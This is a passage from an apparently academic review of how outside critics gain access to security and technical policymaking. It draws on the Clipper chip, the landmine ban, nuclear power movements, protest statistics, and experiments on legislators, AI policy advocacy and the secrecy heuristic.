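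The freeze campaign avoided Cohn's dilemma by making a demand that needed no special vocabulary. Russell Baker, a newspaper columnist whom Meyer quotes, wrote in 1982 that nuclear strategy was nowhere near as hard to understand as economics, on which Reagan wanted everybody to have an opinion. But a simple demand leaves details that somebody has to negotiate later. Meyer doubts that citizen movements can supervise that work, so it tends to go back to the experts.

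### The Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of the chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. The NSA had designed the encryption method and kept it secret. Nobody had to use the chip, but the government also restricted exports of strong encryption, which it classed as a munition.

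Officials had some good reasons for wanting access, since the encryption that protects medical records can also hide terrorist plots. But the proposal required the public to trust a secret design and the agencies holding the keys. The NSA had also lost its near-monopoly on expertise by then. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, and by the 1990s many cryptographers worked in universities and companies.

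In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in the escrow system. Each encrypted call carried a block of data that let investigators identify the chip and get its key. The receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate false blocks until one passed. The call would stay encrypted, but investigators could not use the block to get the key. Blaze had not broken the encryption itself, and officials replied that criminals would find easier ways to avoid surveillance. But Blaze, an outsider, had found a defect that the NSA had either missed or accepted.

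Companies made economic arguments, and they could also refuse to cooperate. According to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress, export controls led many American software companies to weaken the encryption they sold at home as well as abroad. An export licence decision could take months or years, while a customer might agree to a sale in days or weeks. Sellers and users of encryption opposed government standards that did not suit the market. Few private customers wanted a telephone to which the government held a key, so the Clipper chip largely failed as a product.

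Civil liberties groups made the dispute public. They organised petitions against Clipper and used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain government documents, some of which reached the National Research Council's committee. The Electronic Frontier Foundation supported Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who sued over export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that computer source code was a form of speech. Whether the government could require such a licence was a legal question, separate from the design flaws that cryptographers had found in Clipper.

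The administration had moved away from the original chip by 1996, though it kept looking for other forms of key escrow. It greatly relaxed the export rules in January 2000. The critics' victory was substantial but incomplete. Documents leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had also worked secretly to weaken commercial encryption, which outsiders could hardly oppose without knowing about it.

### "If you knew what we knew"

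People who defend a secret policy often say that critics would agree with them if they could see the evidence. In 1982 Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, argued that the government could not explain in detail why it needed to protect information about cryptography, because the reasons were often more sensitive than the information itself. The National Research Council committee recognised, however, that people who suspect the government of hiding a bad policy are unlikely to trust its assurance that the policy is good.

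The committee was unusually well placed to check, because thirteen of its sixteen members received full security clearances and Congress had directed the NSA to cooperate. Its members included Benjamin Civiletti, a former attorney general; Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of the NSA; and Hellman, a pioneer of public-key cryptography. The committee tried to ask the questions that distrustful outsiders would have asked if officials had given them access.

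After the secret briefings, all thirteen cleared members agreed that the public could reasonably debate encryption policy without classified information. Their report gave the example of intelligence about which countries are friendly and which are unfriendly. Officials need it to decide how to treat a particular country, but people deciding on a general policy need to know only that both kinds exist. The committee published its whole report, with no classified annex, and recommended that the government base its policy on open public discussion.

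The thirteen members had heard the agencies' case and still did not endorse existing policy. They thought the government should support much wider use of encryption, which is good evidence against the claim that critics would agree if they knew the secrets. They did agree with the agencies in part, favouring a gradual relaxation of export controls and accepting that wider use of encryption would probably make intelligence gathering harder. Access to secrets may have made some of them more cautious.

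The committee admitted that it could not tell whether an agency had withheld information. It believed the agencies had cooperated because the briefings matched what several members already knew from classified work, and because the agencies had every reason to present their best case. The finding also concerns only one policy, for which the main arguments about privacy, crime, trade and espionage were already public, so it would be less relevant to a policy that depended on a single secret fact.

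Secrecy hindered debate, and critics also had to oppose a policy that the government had not properly described. The National Research Council noted that officials had not fully explained why they rejected some of the alternatives, and its committee could find no clear written statement of the policy as a whole.

Campaigners quickly used the committee's standing to support their case. *NRC Report Calls Admin Crypto Policy Into Question* (1996), a bulletin from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, highlighted the finding about classified information. *Confronting a Crisis*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, stressed the committee's respectability. The administration continued to promote key escrow, but it could no longer easily suggest that only people who hadn't seen the classified information disagreed with it.

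The committee could also be wrong about public matters. It recommended allowing easy export of products that used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which has a 56-bit key. It expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only very well-funded and determined organisations could break it. In 1998 an outside group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, settled the technical question by building a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. John Gilmore, who led the project, had earlier supplied the committee with information.

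### How campaigners got a landmine ban

Armies used anti-personnel landmines to protect positions and slow down attackers, so soldiers had the most authority in debates about whether mines were useful. In 1992 six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They concentrated on what mines did to civilians, often years after a war had ended. A mine explodes when anyone steps on it or touches it, including a child, so campaigners argued that it broke a basic rule of humanitarian law, which requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

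Treating landmines as a humanitarian problem meant that different people were qualified to speak about them. Surgeons could describe the injuries, mine clearers could say how long fields remained dangerous, and survivors could explain what it was like to lose a leg and a livelihood. The campaign also addressed the military question. In 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who led coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, publicly supported a ban. A Red Cross study by a retired British brigadier found that mines had rarely made much difference in past wars. Campaigners could therefore argue that the harm to civilians was too great and that armies would lose little by giving up mines.

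Governments first discussed a ban on landmines at meetings to review a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons. These meetings worked by consensus, so a few reluctant states could block a ban. In May 1996 the participants agreed on tighter rules, such as requiring mines to be detectable and some types to self-destruct after a time. Supporters of a ban thought these rules were far too weak.

Canada then invited sympathetic governments and campaigners to a conference in Ottawa in October 1996. At the end, the foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised many delegates by inviting them back to sign a ban before the end of 1997. What became known as the Ottawa process drew mainly on states that already accepted the goal. When they negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997, a two-thirds majority could decide disputed points. Campaigners attended the talks and advised friendly delegations. The United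 States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, but the other governments refused to weaken the ban, and the United States did not sign.

More than 120 countries signed the treaty in December 1997, which prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines and requires members to clear mined land. The Nautilus Institute's *The Landmine Ban and NGOs* emphasises how quickly governments' views had changed, in under fifteen months. *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace* presents the treaty as proof that small and medium-sized powers can work with civil society. Williams had coordinated the campaign and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with it, so she had good reason to view the process favourably.

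The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all stayed out of the landmine treaty. Moving to a new venue had let supporters write a strong treaty, but it also let countries with some of the largest armies ignore it. Influence was also uneven among the campaign's supporters. In *'Emailed applications are preferred'*, Beier questions the popular account of the ban as a triumph of global civil society. He treats the preference for email in job postings for mine-related work as a symbol of how some people went unheard, despite the movement's celebrated use of new technology.

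### Comparing the three cases

The nuclear column in this table combines the test ban, missile defence and freeze campaigns, which differed from one another in important ways.

| | Nuclear weapons | Encryption | Landmines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies inside | Experts and politicians who were losing the policy argument | Members of Congress and a divided government | Canada and other sympathetic states |
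| Independent expertise | Scientists who studied fallout and missiles | Cryptographers in universities and companies | Surgeons, mine clearers and retired officers |
| Choice of venue | Public protest and Congress, with the decision still in the president's hands | Congress, the courts and the market | A new treaty process without a national veto |
| Change of frame | From national defence to health and survival | From privacy against security to security on both sides | From military usefulness to harm to civilians |
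| Size of the gain | Partial limits, with large arsenals left in place | Clipper abandoned and export rules greatly relaxed | A full ban for members, without several major powers |

Critics did best when they could get evidence without official permission. Researchers could measure strontium in teeth, Blaze could test the escrow system, and a surgeon could count amputations. It was much harder for critics to argue on equal terms about which cities the military intended to bomb or how an intelligence agency used intercepted messages.

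Critics sometimes changed the frame of a debate while keeping the language of security. Landmine campaigners largely replaced a military frame with a humanitarian one, but encryption's defenders could say that it protected the country from spies and criminals. The National Research Council committee also argued that encryption could support law enforcement by reducing economic espionage, and national security by protecting vital computer networks. The freeze campaign accepted that Americans feared the Soviet Union and shaped its demand to address that fear.

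Inside allies mattered in every case, but their powers differed. Nuclear dissenters could give campaigners information and credibility but could not sign a treaty, while Axworthy could call a conference. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, reviews campaigns from landmines to nuclear weapons and concludes that uncertainty about policy, the possibility of reframing the issue, substantial resources and strategic partnerships are all important to success. The landmine campaign fits these conditions well. Krause describes the assessment as preliminary, and a list drawn from past campaigns cannot show how many of the conditions a new campaign would need.

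### Would governments have done it anyway?

A sceptic could explain much of this without giving critics a large role. The 1963 test ban let the superpowers keep developing weapons through underground tests while making it harder for other countries to develop their own. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also frightened both governments into seeking an agreement. ABM systems were expensive and might not have worked, so the leaders who limited them gave up relatively little. After 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had his own reasons to seek arms reductions.

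For encryption, the sceptical explanation is mainly commercial. Internet businesses needed secure payments, and American companies did not want to lose sales to foreign competitors. The National Research Council committee thought that encryption would inevitably spread in the long run because knowledge of it crossed borders easily. Civil liberties groups might therefore have won with much weaker arguments, as long as the software industry was on their side. But commercial interests did not guarantee the outcome. Companies already had these interests in 1993, yet the government resisted for years, and the dispute over trust and free speech made its position harder to defend.

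The landmine ban is open to a similar objection, since many of the countries that signed did not depend heavily on mines. Countries that considered mines essential, such as South Korea, mostly refused. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which suggests that the humanitarian frame had limited influence once governments felt threatened. But military interests cannot easily explain why so many states accepted a complete ban in 1997 after failing to agree on one in 1996, since mines had not become noticeably less useful in those eighteen months. Campaigners had, however, helped persuade governments to change the venue and the voting rule.

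## Comparisons between countries and counts of who is heard

The history of one campaign can't show what a government would have done without it. Researchers can get a little closer by comparing campaigns. They can follow opposition to one technology in several countries, where the issue is roughly the same but the institutions differ, which helps to show whether critics' chances depend on the political system. They can also compare campaigns on different issues within one country, which helps to show whether those chances depend on the subject. Neither comparison is as reliable as an experiment, because countries and issues also differ in ways that nobody has measured.

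### Nuclear power in four countries

Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared the movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany in the 1970s. All four countries had large nuclear power programmes, and the industrial and government interests behind them were very similar at first, but the movements behaved differently and got different results. Kitschelt attributed this to the political opportunity structure, meaning the features of a political system that make it easier or harder for a movement to be heard and to win.

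Kitschelt asked how open each system was to demands from outside, a distinction he took from Peter Eisinger's 1973 study of protest in American cities. A system is more open if it has several competing parties, a legislature that can act independently of the executive, and many ways for groups to reach officials. He also asked how well the state could carry out its policies. A strong state in this sense is centralised, has considerable control over companies and investment, and is rarely at risk of being overruled in court.

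| Country | Open to outside demands | Able to carry out policy | Main strategies of critics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Parties, elections and a referendum | A limit on the number of reactors and a planned phase-out |
| United States | Yes | No | Lobbying, hearings and lawsuits | Tighter rules, delays and higher costs |
| West Germany | No | No | Lawsuits, site occupations and mass demonstrations | Long delays and a new Green party |
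| France | No | Yes | Mass demonstrations | Little change to the programme |

In Sweden, Thorbjörn Fälldin campaigned against nuclear power and became prime minister in 1976. After a referendum in 1980, parliament limited the country to twelve reactors and promised to close them all by 2010, but later governments abandoned that promise. French critics had no comparable way to influence policy. In 1977 a police grenade killed a demonstrator at Creys-Malville, where the state was building an experimental reactor, and construction continued. The Socialists took office in 1981 and allowed local referendums on nuclear projects, but regional bodies could overrule the results.

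The sociologist William Gamson distinguished procedural gains, such as a right to take part in hearings, from substantive gains, or changes in policy. Kitschelt added structural gains, or changes in the political system, such as the rise of the West German Greens. Procedural gains are close to what access means here, and critics won more of them in the two open systems. But West German critics, who won few, still delayed the nuclear programme about as effectively as American critics did. Openness therefore seems to have affected who got a hearing, while the results depended at least as much on whether the government could carry out its plans.

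West German courts added to the delays by imposing a de facto moratorium on new plants until the government found a way to dispose of the waste, according to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*. Yet Kitschelt knew of no case in West Germany or the United States in which an appeals court had permanently revoked a licence to build or run a reactor. Critics who went to court mostly won delays, which were expensive for power station builders in the 1970s.

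The West German government hoped to solve its nuclear waste problem with a reprocessing and disposal site at Gorleben, in Lower Saxony. In March 1979 an international commission, which included well-known critics of nuclear power, met to review the plan. The Three Mile Island accident happened the same week, and more than 50,000 people demonstrated against the project. Ernst Albrecht, the state's prime minister, then announced that the reprocessing plant was technically feasible but politically impossible, so the technical case did not settle the decision. The episode also shows that a country Kitschelt classed as closed could include critics in a policy review when a politician needed them.

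A serious weakness of Kitschelt's theory is that only one country represents each combination of openness and strength, so anything else peculiar to France could explain the French result equally well. Kitschelt considered one such alternative, that governments protect nuclear power from critics when the country has no strong oil companies of its own. This fits France and the United States, but Sweden and West Germany also had fairly weak energy industries and still retreated from nuclear power. His predictions about strategy are also only roughly right. American critics had plenty of quieter options, yet police arrested more than 1,400 people in 1977 for occupying a reactor site at Seabrook, New Hampshire.

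A country's general openness may also be a poor guide to its openness on a particular issue. Meyer and Minkoff (2004) distinguish openness in the political system as a whole from openness to particular groups. The United States was an open system in the 1950s by most standards, yet a policy monopoly ran its nuclear power programme. A technical or security frame might similarly close one subject in a country where most others are open. Kitschelt's comparison cannot test this, because nuclear power was a technical subject in all four countries.

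Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* extended the comparison to anti-nuclear movements in 18 wealthy countries before the Chernobyl accident. A movement's effect on its country's nuclear programme depended on political institutions, but also on public opinion, conflict within the elite and how achievable the movement's goals were. How much each factor mattered depended on what the movement wanted. A group that wants to stop all new reactors may need different allies from one that wants to close reactors already running.

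### Do movements on security issues achieve less?

If security framing shuts critics out, peace movements should have less effect on policy than movements on other subjects. Giugni's *Social protest and policy change* (2004) comes closest to testing this statistically. It compares ecology, anti-nuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland from 1975 to 1995. Giugni expected peace movements to have the most difficulty influencing policy, because they challenge what a state regards as its core interests and because they deal with foreign policy, where other countries limit what any government can do. He expected ecology movements to have the least difficulty, with anti-nuclear movements in between.

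Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, gives the American results in detail. He counted the protests reported each year in the Sunday and Monday editions of the New York Times. He measured policy by environmental spending, nuclear power's share of electricity, construction permits for reactors, and defence's share of federal spending. He then tested whether protest in one year was associated with a change in policy the next, first alone and then in combination with political allies and favourable public opinion.

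The table gives some of his standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.45 means that when protest was one standard deviation higher, the following year's change in policy was 0.45 standard deviations higher. "Allies" here means public statements by politicians in favour of the movement's goals.

| Movement and policy | Direction the movement wanted | Protest alone | Protest, allies and public opinion together |
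|---|---|---|---|
| Ecology: federal environmental spending | Up | 0.02 | 0.66 (significant at 1%) |
| Anti-nuclear: nuclear share of electricity | Down | −0.31 | −0.44 (significant at 10%) |
| Peace: defence spending | Down | 0.45 (significant at 10%) | 0.29 |

None of the movements had a significant effect in the direction it wanted through protest alone. The ecology and anti-nuclear movements seemed to have some effect when they had support from politicians or the public. For the peace movement, every combination of protest and support Giugni tried was associated with higher defence spending, though mostly not significantly. More peace protests did lead politicians to make more public statements in favour of peace (coefficient 0.45, significant at 10%). Politicians therefore heard the movement, in the sense used earlier, but these figures give no sign that they acted on its demands.

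The results from the other two countries are similar for peace movements. *The Policy Impact of Social Movements* (Giugni and Yamasaki 2009) reproduces the book's summary of all three countries. Giugni tested the combination of protest and political allies once for each movement in each country, making nine tests. Three showed an effect in the direction the movement wanted: American ecology, Swiss ecology and Italian anti-nuclear protest. None of the three tests for peace movements did. This is only weak evidence that peace movements differ from the others, because three effects distributed at random among nine tests would miss all the peace movements about a quarter of the time.

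### How much the peace result can bear

Giugni had between 15 and 20 yearly observations for each American test, too few to control for other factors. He argues that controls would probably have made the effects look even smaller. That may be right for ecology, but it is doubtful for defence, because the Reagan administration's military build-up in the early 1980s both raised spending and provoked protests. If protest slightly slowed the build-up, a simple correlation would not show it, because spending was also rising fast in the years with the most protest.

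Defence spending is also a poor measure of what peace campaigners wanted. The nuclear freeze campaign aimed to halt the nuclear arms race, and protesters in 1991 aimed to keep the country out of the Gulf War. Either group could have succeeded without much effect on the next year's budget. Giugni acknowledges that the measure is indirect. Nuclear electricity production is a poor measure for a different reason. A protest can hardly change how much existing reactors produce a year later.

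Some effects may also have appeared by chance. Giugni's American table for protest combined with allies or public opinion contains 25 coefficients, and about two or three would pass a 10% test even if protest had no effect. Six passed, including one for the peace movement in the wrong direction. The tests overlap, so this is only a rough comparison, but it is a reason for caution about any single result.

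Giugni and Yamasaki reanalysed the data using qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. They divided the 21 years into periods of unusually high or low protest, which gave them 30 cases, and checked whether policy had clearly changed two years later, or five years later for nuclear power.

| Movement | Policy changed after high protest | Policy changed after low protest |
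|---|---|---|
| Ecology | 3 of 4 cases | 0 of 5 cases |
| Anti-nuclear | 1 of 4 cases | 1 of 4 cases |
| Peace | 1 of 6 cases | 5 of 7 cases |

Military policy mostly changed when peace movements were quiet. Two of the five cases are the United States in 1987–89, as the Cold War was ending, and in 1992–93, after it had ended. The most likely explanation is that a growing foreign threat leads governments to arm and people to protest, and that both stop when the threat recedes. The protests of the early 1980s may also have had an effect that took more than two years to appear. The exception is Switzerland in 1989–91, where the peace movement had allies in parliament and considerable public support. In November 1989 more than a third of voters supported abolishing the army.

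This second method supported Giugni's main conclusions about movements but not his tentative ones about countries. He had found the strongest joint effects in the United States and the weakest in Italy, but in the reanalysis Italy fitted the theory best. Giugni and Yamasaki had some Italian opinion data that the book lacked, which may explain part of the difference. Their Italian result also depends on a questionable case. They treat the Italian anti-nuclear protests of 1986 as having no allies in parliament when they compare movements but as having some when they compare countries, although the score they give is below the cut-off for both. These data are therefore little help in judging which country's institutions are most favourable to critics.

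Another difficulty is that the peace movement differed from the others in two ways, since it dealt with both security and foreign policy. The American anti-nuclear movement offers a partial check, because Giugni regarded nuclear power as a domestic issue that was also a core interest of the state. That movement did about as well as the ecology movement. He concluded that foreign policy was harder to influence than domestic policy, and that threatening a core interest at home made little difference. If he is right, security framing of a domestic issue might harm critics less than the peace movement's record suggests. But Giugni didn't measure how officials described issues. His data concern movements whose subject was security throughout, so they can't show what happens when officials start calling an ordinary issue a security matter.

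According to a review of *Social Protest and Policy Change*, the events that provoke a movement also put pressure on institutions and shift public opinion, so protest and policy may change together without either causing the other. Better statistics might not solve this problem. The review suggests memoirs and archives as further sources, but using them means relying again on case histories, which have their own weaknesses.

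### Counting comments and committee seats

Other researchers have studied access more directly, by counting who takes part. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before making it final. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Yackee examined more than 30 of these rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, choosing ordinary rules that had attracted little public attention. Business interests sent about 57% of the comments and public interest groups about 6%. The Yackees also checked whether each final rule involved more or less regulation than the proposed version. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction others wanted, and business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments.

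Anyone could comment on these rules, so formal access was equal, but businesses had more influence. They may have sent more useful technical information, or agencies may have feared lawsuits from companies more than from anyone else. The Yackees' results are compatible with both explanations. The results might also differ for a famous rule with hundreds of thousands of comments, although a large number of comments does not guarantee influence. The Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

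Counts of public comments are least informative about security policy. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires agencies to invite comments, exempts any "military or foreign affairs function of the United States". A researcher who counts comments will therefore mostly study labour, transport and environmental rules, and will find no comments on many of the decisions from which security framing might have excluded people. That absence reflects the legal exemption and does not show how many people wanted to object.

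Seats on committees are scarcer than comments, so officials must choose who gets them. Anne Rasmussen and Vibeke Gross studied this choice for the European Commission's advisory committees in *Biased Access?* (2015). A committee full of companies might reflect the officials' preferences, or perhaps few charities applied or could afford to send someone to Brussels. Separating these explanations requires knowing who was refused a seat, but governments publish lists of members far more often than lists of rejected applicants.

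### Complicated subjects and subjects nobody is watching

Complex issues tend to get little public attention, which makes it hard to know whether complexity or lack of attention keeps critics out. Critics kept out by complexity need to learn the subject or hire people who know it, as AIDS activists did. If the problem is lack of attention, a campaign or a scandal might help them more than technical papers.

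William Gormley's *Regulatory Issue Networks in a Federal System* (1986) sorts regulatory issues by both complexity and public attention. Business has its best chance on complex issues that get little attention, which Gormley called "boardroom politics". Citizen groups and politicians do best on simple issues that get a lot of attention. Complex, widely noticed issues are the most useful for separating the effect of complexity from the effect of low attention, because experts are still needed but the public is watching them.

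In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that public attention matters most. He studied rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters cared about them, and company managers' organisations usually got what they wanted. Politicians and journalists deferred to the managers' expertise, and governments often left the details to small working groups in which managers were well represented. Culpepper contrasted this with executive pay. The law on pay is also technical, but high salaries angered voters, which gave politicians a reason to overrule the managers.

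This comparison comes close to holding complexity constant while attention varies, since both subjects belong to company law and involve many of the same organisations. But a voter can understand a chief executive's salary without knowing any law, while a takeover defence takes some explaining, so pay may have attracted attention partly because it was easier to understand. Culpepper's evidence also comes from case studies, so it supports a mechanism but does not provide an average effect.

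Heike Klüver studied lobbying on a much larger scale, covering 2,696 interest groups and 56 proposals from the European Commission. She used software to estimate each group's position from its submission to a public consultation, and checked whether the Commission's final proposal had moved towards that position. Klüver argues that officials drafting a complex proposal need more information from outside, which gives groups something to offer in return for influence. In *The Contextual Nature of Lobbying* (2011), she found that success varied with how much attention an issue received and with how large a group's side was compared with its opponents. The characteristics of individual groups had no systematic effect.

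This is fairly encouraging for outside critics, since a small charity may do as well as a rich company when both are on the larger side. But Klüver's method compares outcomes with preferences, which tends to overestimate influence. It also covers only groups that responded to the consultation, so it would miss anyone who found the proposal too technical to answer. This is a particular problem for studying whether technical framing discourages people.

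### What a global index of AI governance measures

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), the newest large count, surveys 135 countries and jurisdictions, with evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. More than 160 researchers, reviewers and coordinators worked on it. One of its 38 indicators covers government mechanisms for including civil society organisations in AI policy. Researchers score whether the government consulted such organisations when drafting its national AI policy, whether the policy provides for continuing participation or oversight, and whether any mechanism actually operates. They also look at whether the provisions address diversity, accountability and resources for taking part.

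This is more demanding than asking whether a consultation took place. A committee that never meets scores lower than one that does, and the question about resources is relevant because unpaid volunteers struggle to attend meetings. Four other indicators count what civil society organisations do, such as campaigning on AI and workers' rights or on safety. Those four are less useful for studying access, because a country with many active groups could score well on them even if ministers refused to meet those groups.

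The indicator on government mechanisms makes up only 2% of a country's overall score before penalties. A country can therefore rank highly while giving critics no role, so the indicator itself is more useful than the ranking for studying access. The index also reduces the score of a law or policy by 10% if it exempts defence and security. These reductions are a useful record of where AI is exempt from the ordinary rules on security grounds, but they don't show whether critics were able to argue against the exemptions.

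The researchers relied on public evidence that others can verify, so governments that publish more will tend to score higher. A private meeting at which a critic changed a minister's mind would not affect the scores. The researchers sometimes accepted the European Union's AI Act as equivalent to a national law, which means EU members' scores are not fully independent of one another.

Adeleke and colleagues state that the index doesn't assess whether the measures it records are effective. As Arnstein warned, a government can consult charities widely and still publish the text it had already written. A government with no formal mechanism might still change a bill because of a court case or a newspaper investigation.

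## Experiments on legislators and the public

Giugni could not tell whether American peace protests had reduced defence spending, because the same military build-up had driven up both spending and protest. An experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random which legislators receive which message, so the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. Any clear difference in how they respond is then likely due to the message.

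Experiments can show whether a frame or message changes what someone thinks or does next, but they usually don't show whether an institution then becomes more or less open to critics. Researchers can randomise an email, a news report or the word "secret" on a document, but they can't randomly assign AI bills to an intelligence committee or a consumer protection committee, which is the kind of change that matters most in theories of securitisation and policy monopoly.

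### Stories and expert information

In late 2021, two political scientists emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators on behalf of a think tank that works on AI, inviting them to a webinar on AI that December. The experiment, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), tested whether legislators respond better to stories or to expert information when the subject is technical.

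The email had six versions, combining three kinds of content with two frames. Some emails gave neutral facts about AI and linked to a fact sheet, others told a story, and a control version gave only the think tank's background and a link to its website. One frame presented AI as a matter of economic and technological competition, and the other stressed its ethical and social effects. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives two examples of the stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and the other about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

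Schiff and Schiff counted a legislator as engaged if someone clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. These are relative increases, so if five offices in a hundred had responded to the control email, about 6.4 would have responded to the expert information and 6.7 to a story. The ethical frame did as well as the economic one among both Republicans and Democrats.

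The result is evidence against the belief that advocates need expertise to get legislators' attention on technical subjects. Legislators who knew little about AI were as willing to read about a wrongful arrest as to read a fact sheet. But the think tank sent every version, so legislators who read about Williams also knew that a specialist organisation had chosen the story. A tenants' union might have had less success with the same email. The experiment compared two ways of getting attention but did not test the technical frame itself, since no version told legislators that AI was best left to experts.

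The think tank was also offering help and asking for very little. A click shows that someone in the office noticed the message, so the think tank was heard in the sense used earlier. It would have gained access only if a legislator had invited it to a hearing or asked for its views on a bill.

*When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021), a study of childcare policy, found that stories can reduce state legislators' support for the policy they are meant to promote. A vivid story may hold a legislator's attention and still make them less likely to support the policy.

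Legislators engaged more in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Outsiders may have their best chance before legislators settle on a group of advisers, although legislators in these states may just have had more to learn. The emails drew less engagement in legislatures with fewer staff and shorter sessions, where legislators probably had less help from other sources.

The emails went out a year before ChatGPT was released, when few legislators had a firm position on AI. Schiff (2025), in *How new issues become polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states to examine whether AI, which had looked like a bipartisan issue, was becoming more partisan. If so, a legislator today might see the Williams story as the other party's issue and delete the email.

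The experiment was part of a larger project. In *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff (2022) also analysed federal documents, news coverage and social media. He concluded that the public had little part in shaping concrete policies and that the AI agenda "remains primarily expert-driven". A good story can apparently help an advocate get a legislator's initial attention without changing who sets the agenda.

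### Protest as politicians see it

Groups without a think tank's contacts often protest instead. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that politicians take protesters seriously when they display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) tested this on 269 Belgian politicians, most of them members of the national and regional parliaments. Almost two-thirds of those they approached took part, a high rate for such busy people.

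Interviewers visited the politicians in their offices between March and May 2015 and showed each one two fictional television reports, about a minute long, on a march in Brussels for a quicker and clearer asylum procedure. The demand was the same in every report, but the reports varied in the size of the march (about 500 or more than 5,000 participants), whether the marchers shared one message or had several, with some calling for peace in Syria, whether they were peaceful or broke shop windows, and whether they had planned another march. After each report the politicians rated, from 0 to 10, how much it interested them, whether they agreed with the marchers, and whether they might take action, such as asking a question in parliament.

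The table shows how many points each feature added to the ratings.

| Feature of the march | Importance of the issue | Agreement with the marchers | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large numbers | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| A single message | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Peaceful behaviour | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.38 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Signs of commitment | 0.18 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.16 (not significant) |

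A march with all four features scored about 5.3 for intention to act, compared with 4.2 for a march with none. Adding a call for peace in Syria weakened the marchers' case, even though hardly any Belgian politician opposed peace there. Wouters and Walgrave conclude that a muddled message does harm whether or not people object to the extra demand. Whether Belgians marched alongside the asylum seekers made no significant difference.

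The politicians' existing views mattered far more than anything the marchers did. The predicted score for intention to act was about 9.5 for a French-speaking, left-wing asylum specialist with the most favourable views, and 2.2 for that politician's exact opposite. But the protest features moved both kinds of politician by similar amounts. Wouters and Walgrave ran 48 tests of whether a feature worked better on some politicians than on others, and found no case where it did.

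This helps interpret Giugni's results, in which protest seemed to influence policy only when politicians or the public supported it. Researchers usually treat such allies as something a movement either has or lacks. The Belgian experiment suggests that a well-run protest can create some allies, though probably not many, since all four features together produced a shift of about one point on an eleven-point scale.

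The experiment is limited evidence about critics' access. Every politician saw a protest, so the results show which protests do better, but not whether protesting is better than not protesting. The two reports each politician saw were opposites in every respect, which may have made the purpose of the study easy to guess. Politicians could also say they might ask a parliamentary question without having to ask one. Finally, the marchers' demand was easy to understand, whereas politicians might doubt that people marching about the testing of AI models understood the subject. The experiment didn't measure how much that doubt would matter.

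Leuschner (2024) comes closer to the question of access by studying politicians' immediate reactions to protest, such as meeting the protesters and listening to their demands. She argues that these reactions make a change of policy more likely. Her work also concerns features of the protest, such as its size and peacefulness, not how officials have framed the subject.

### What the word "secret" adds

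Critics of security policy usually have to argue from public evidence against officials who have secret evidence. People may assume that the public evidence is worse, even if it is just as good. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2013) reports three experiments that tested this in the context of American foreign policy. In the first, people recommending which foreign political candidates to support gave more weight to information when they believed it was secret.

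The second experiment used two government papers from 1995 about whether the United States should stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. According to the Lowy Institute's *Want your report to be read and believed*, the State Department's paper favoured intervening and the National Security Council's paper opposed it. Schneier's *Secret Information Is More Trusted* explains that both were real documents the government had since released. The researchers told some participants that the first paper had been classified and told others that the second had been. Participants tended to rate whichever paper they thought had been secret more highly.

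The third experiment found the same effect with a single document, and also found that people judged others' decisions more favourably when those decisions relied on secret information. The effects were not large. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports average quality ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information, on a scale from 1 to 11.

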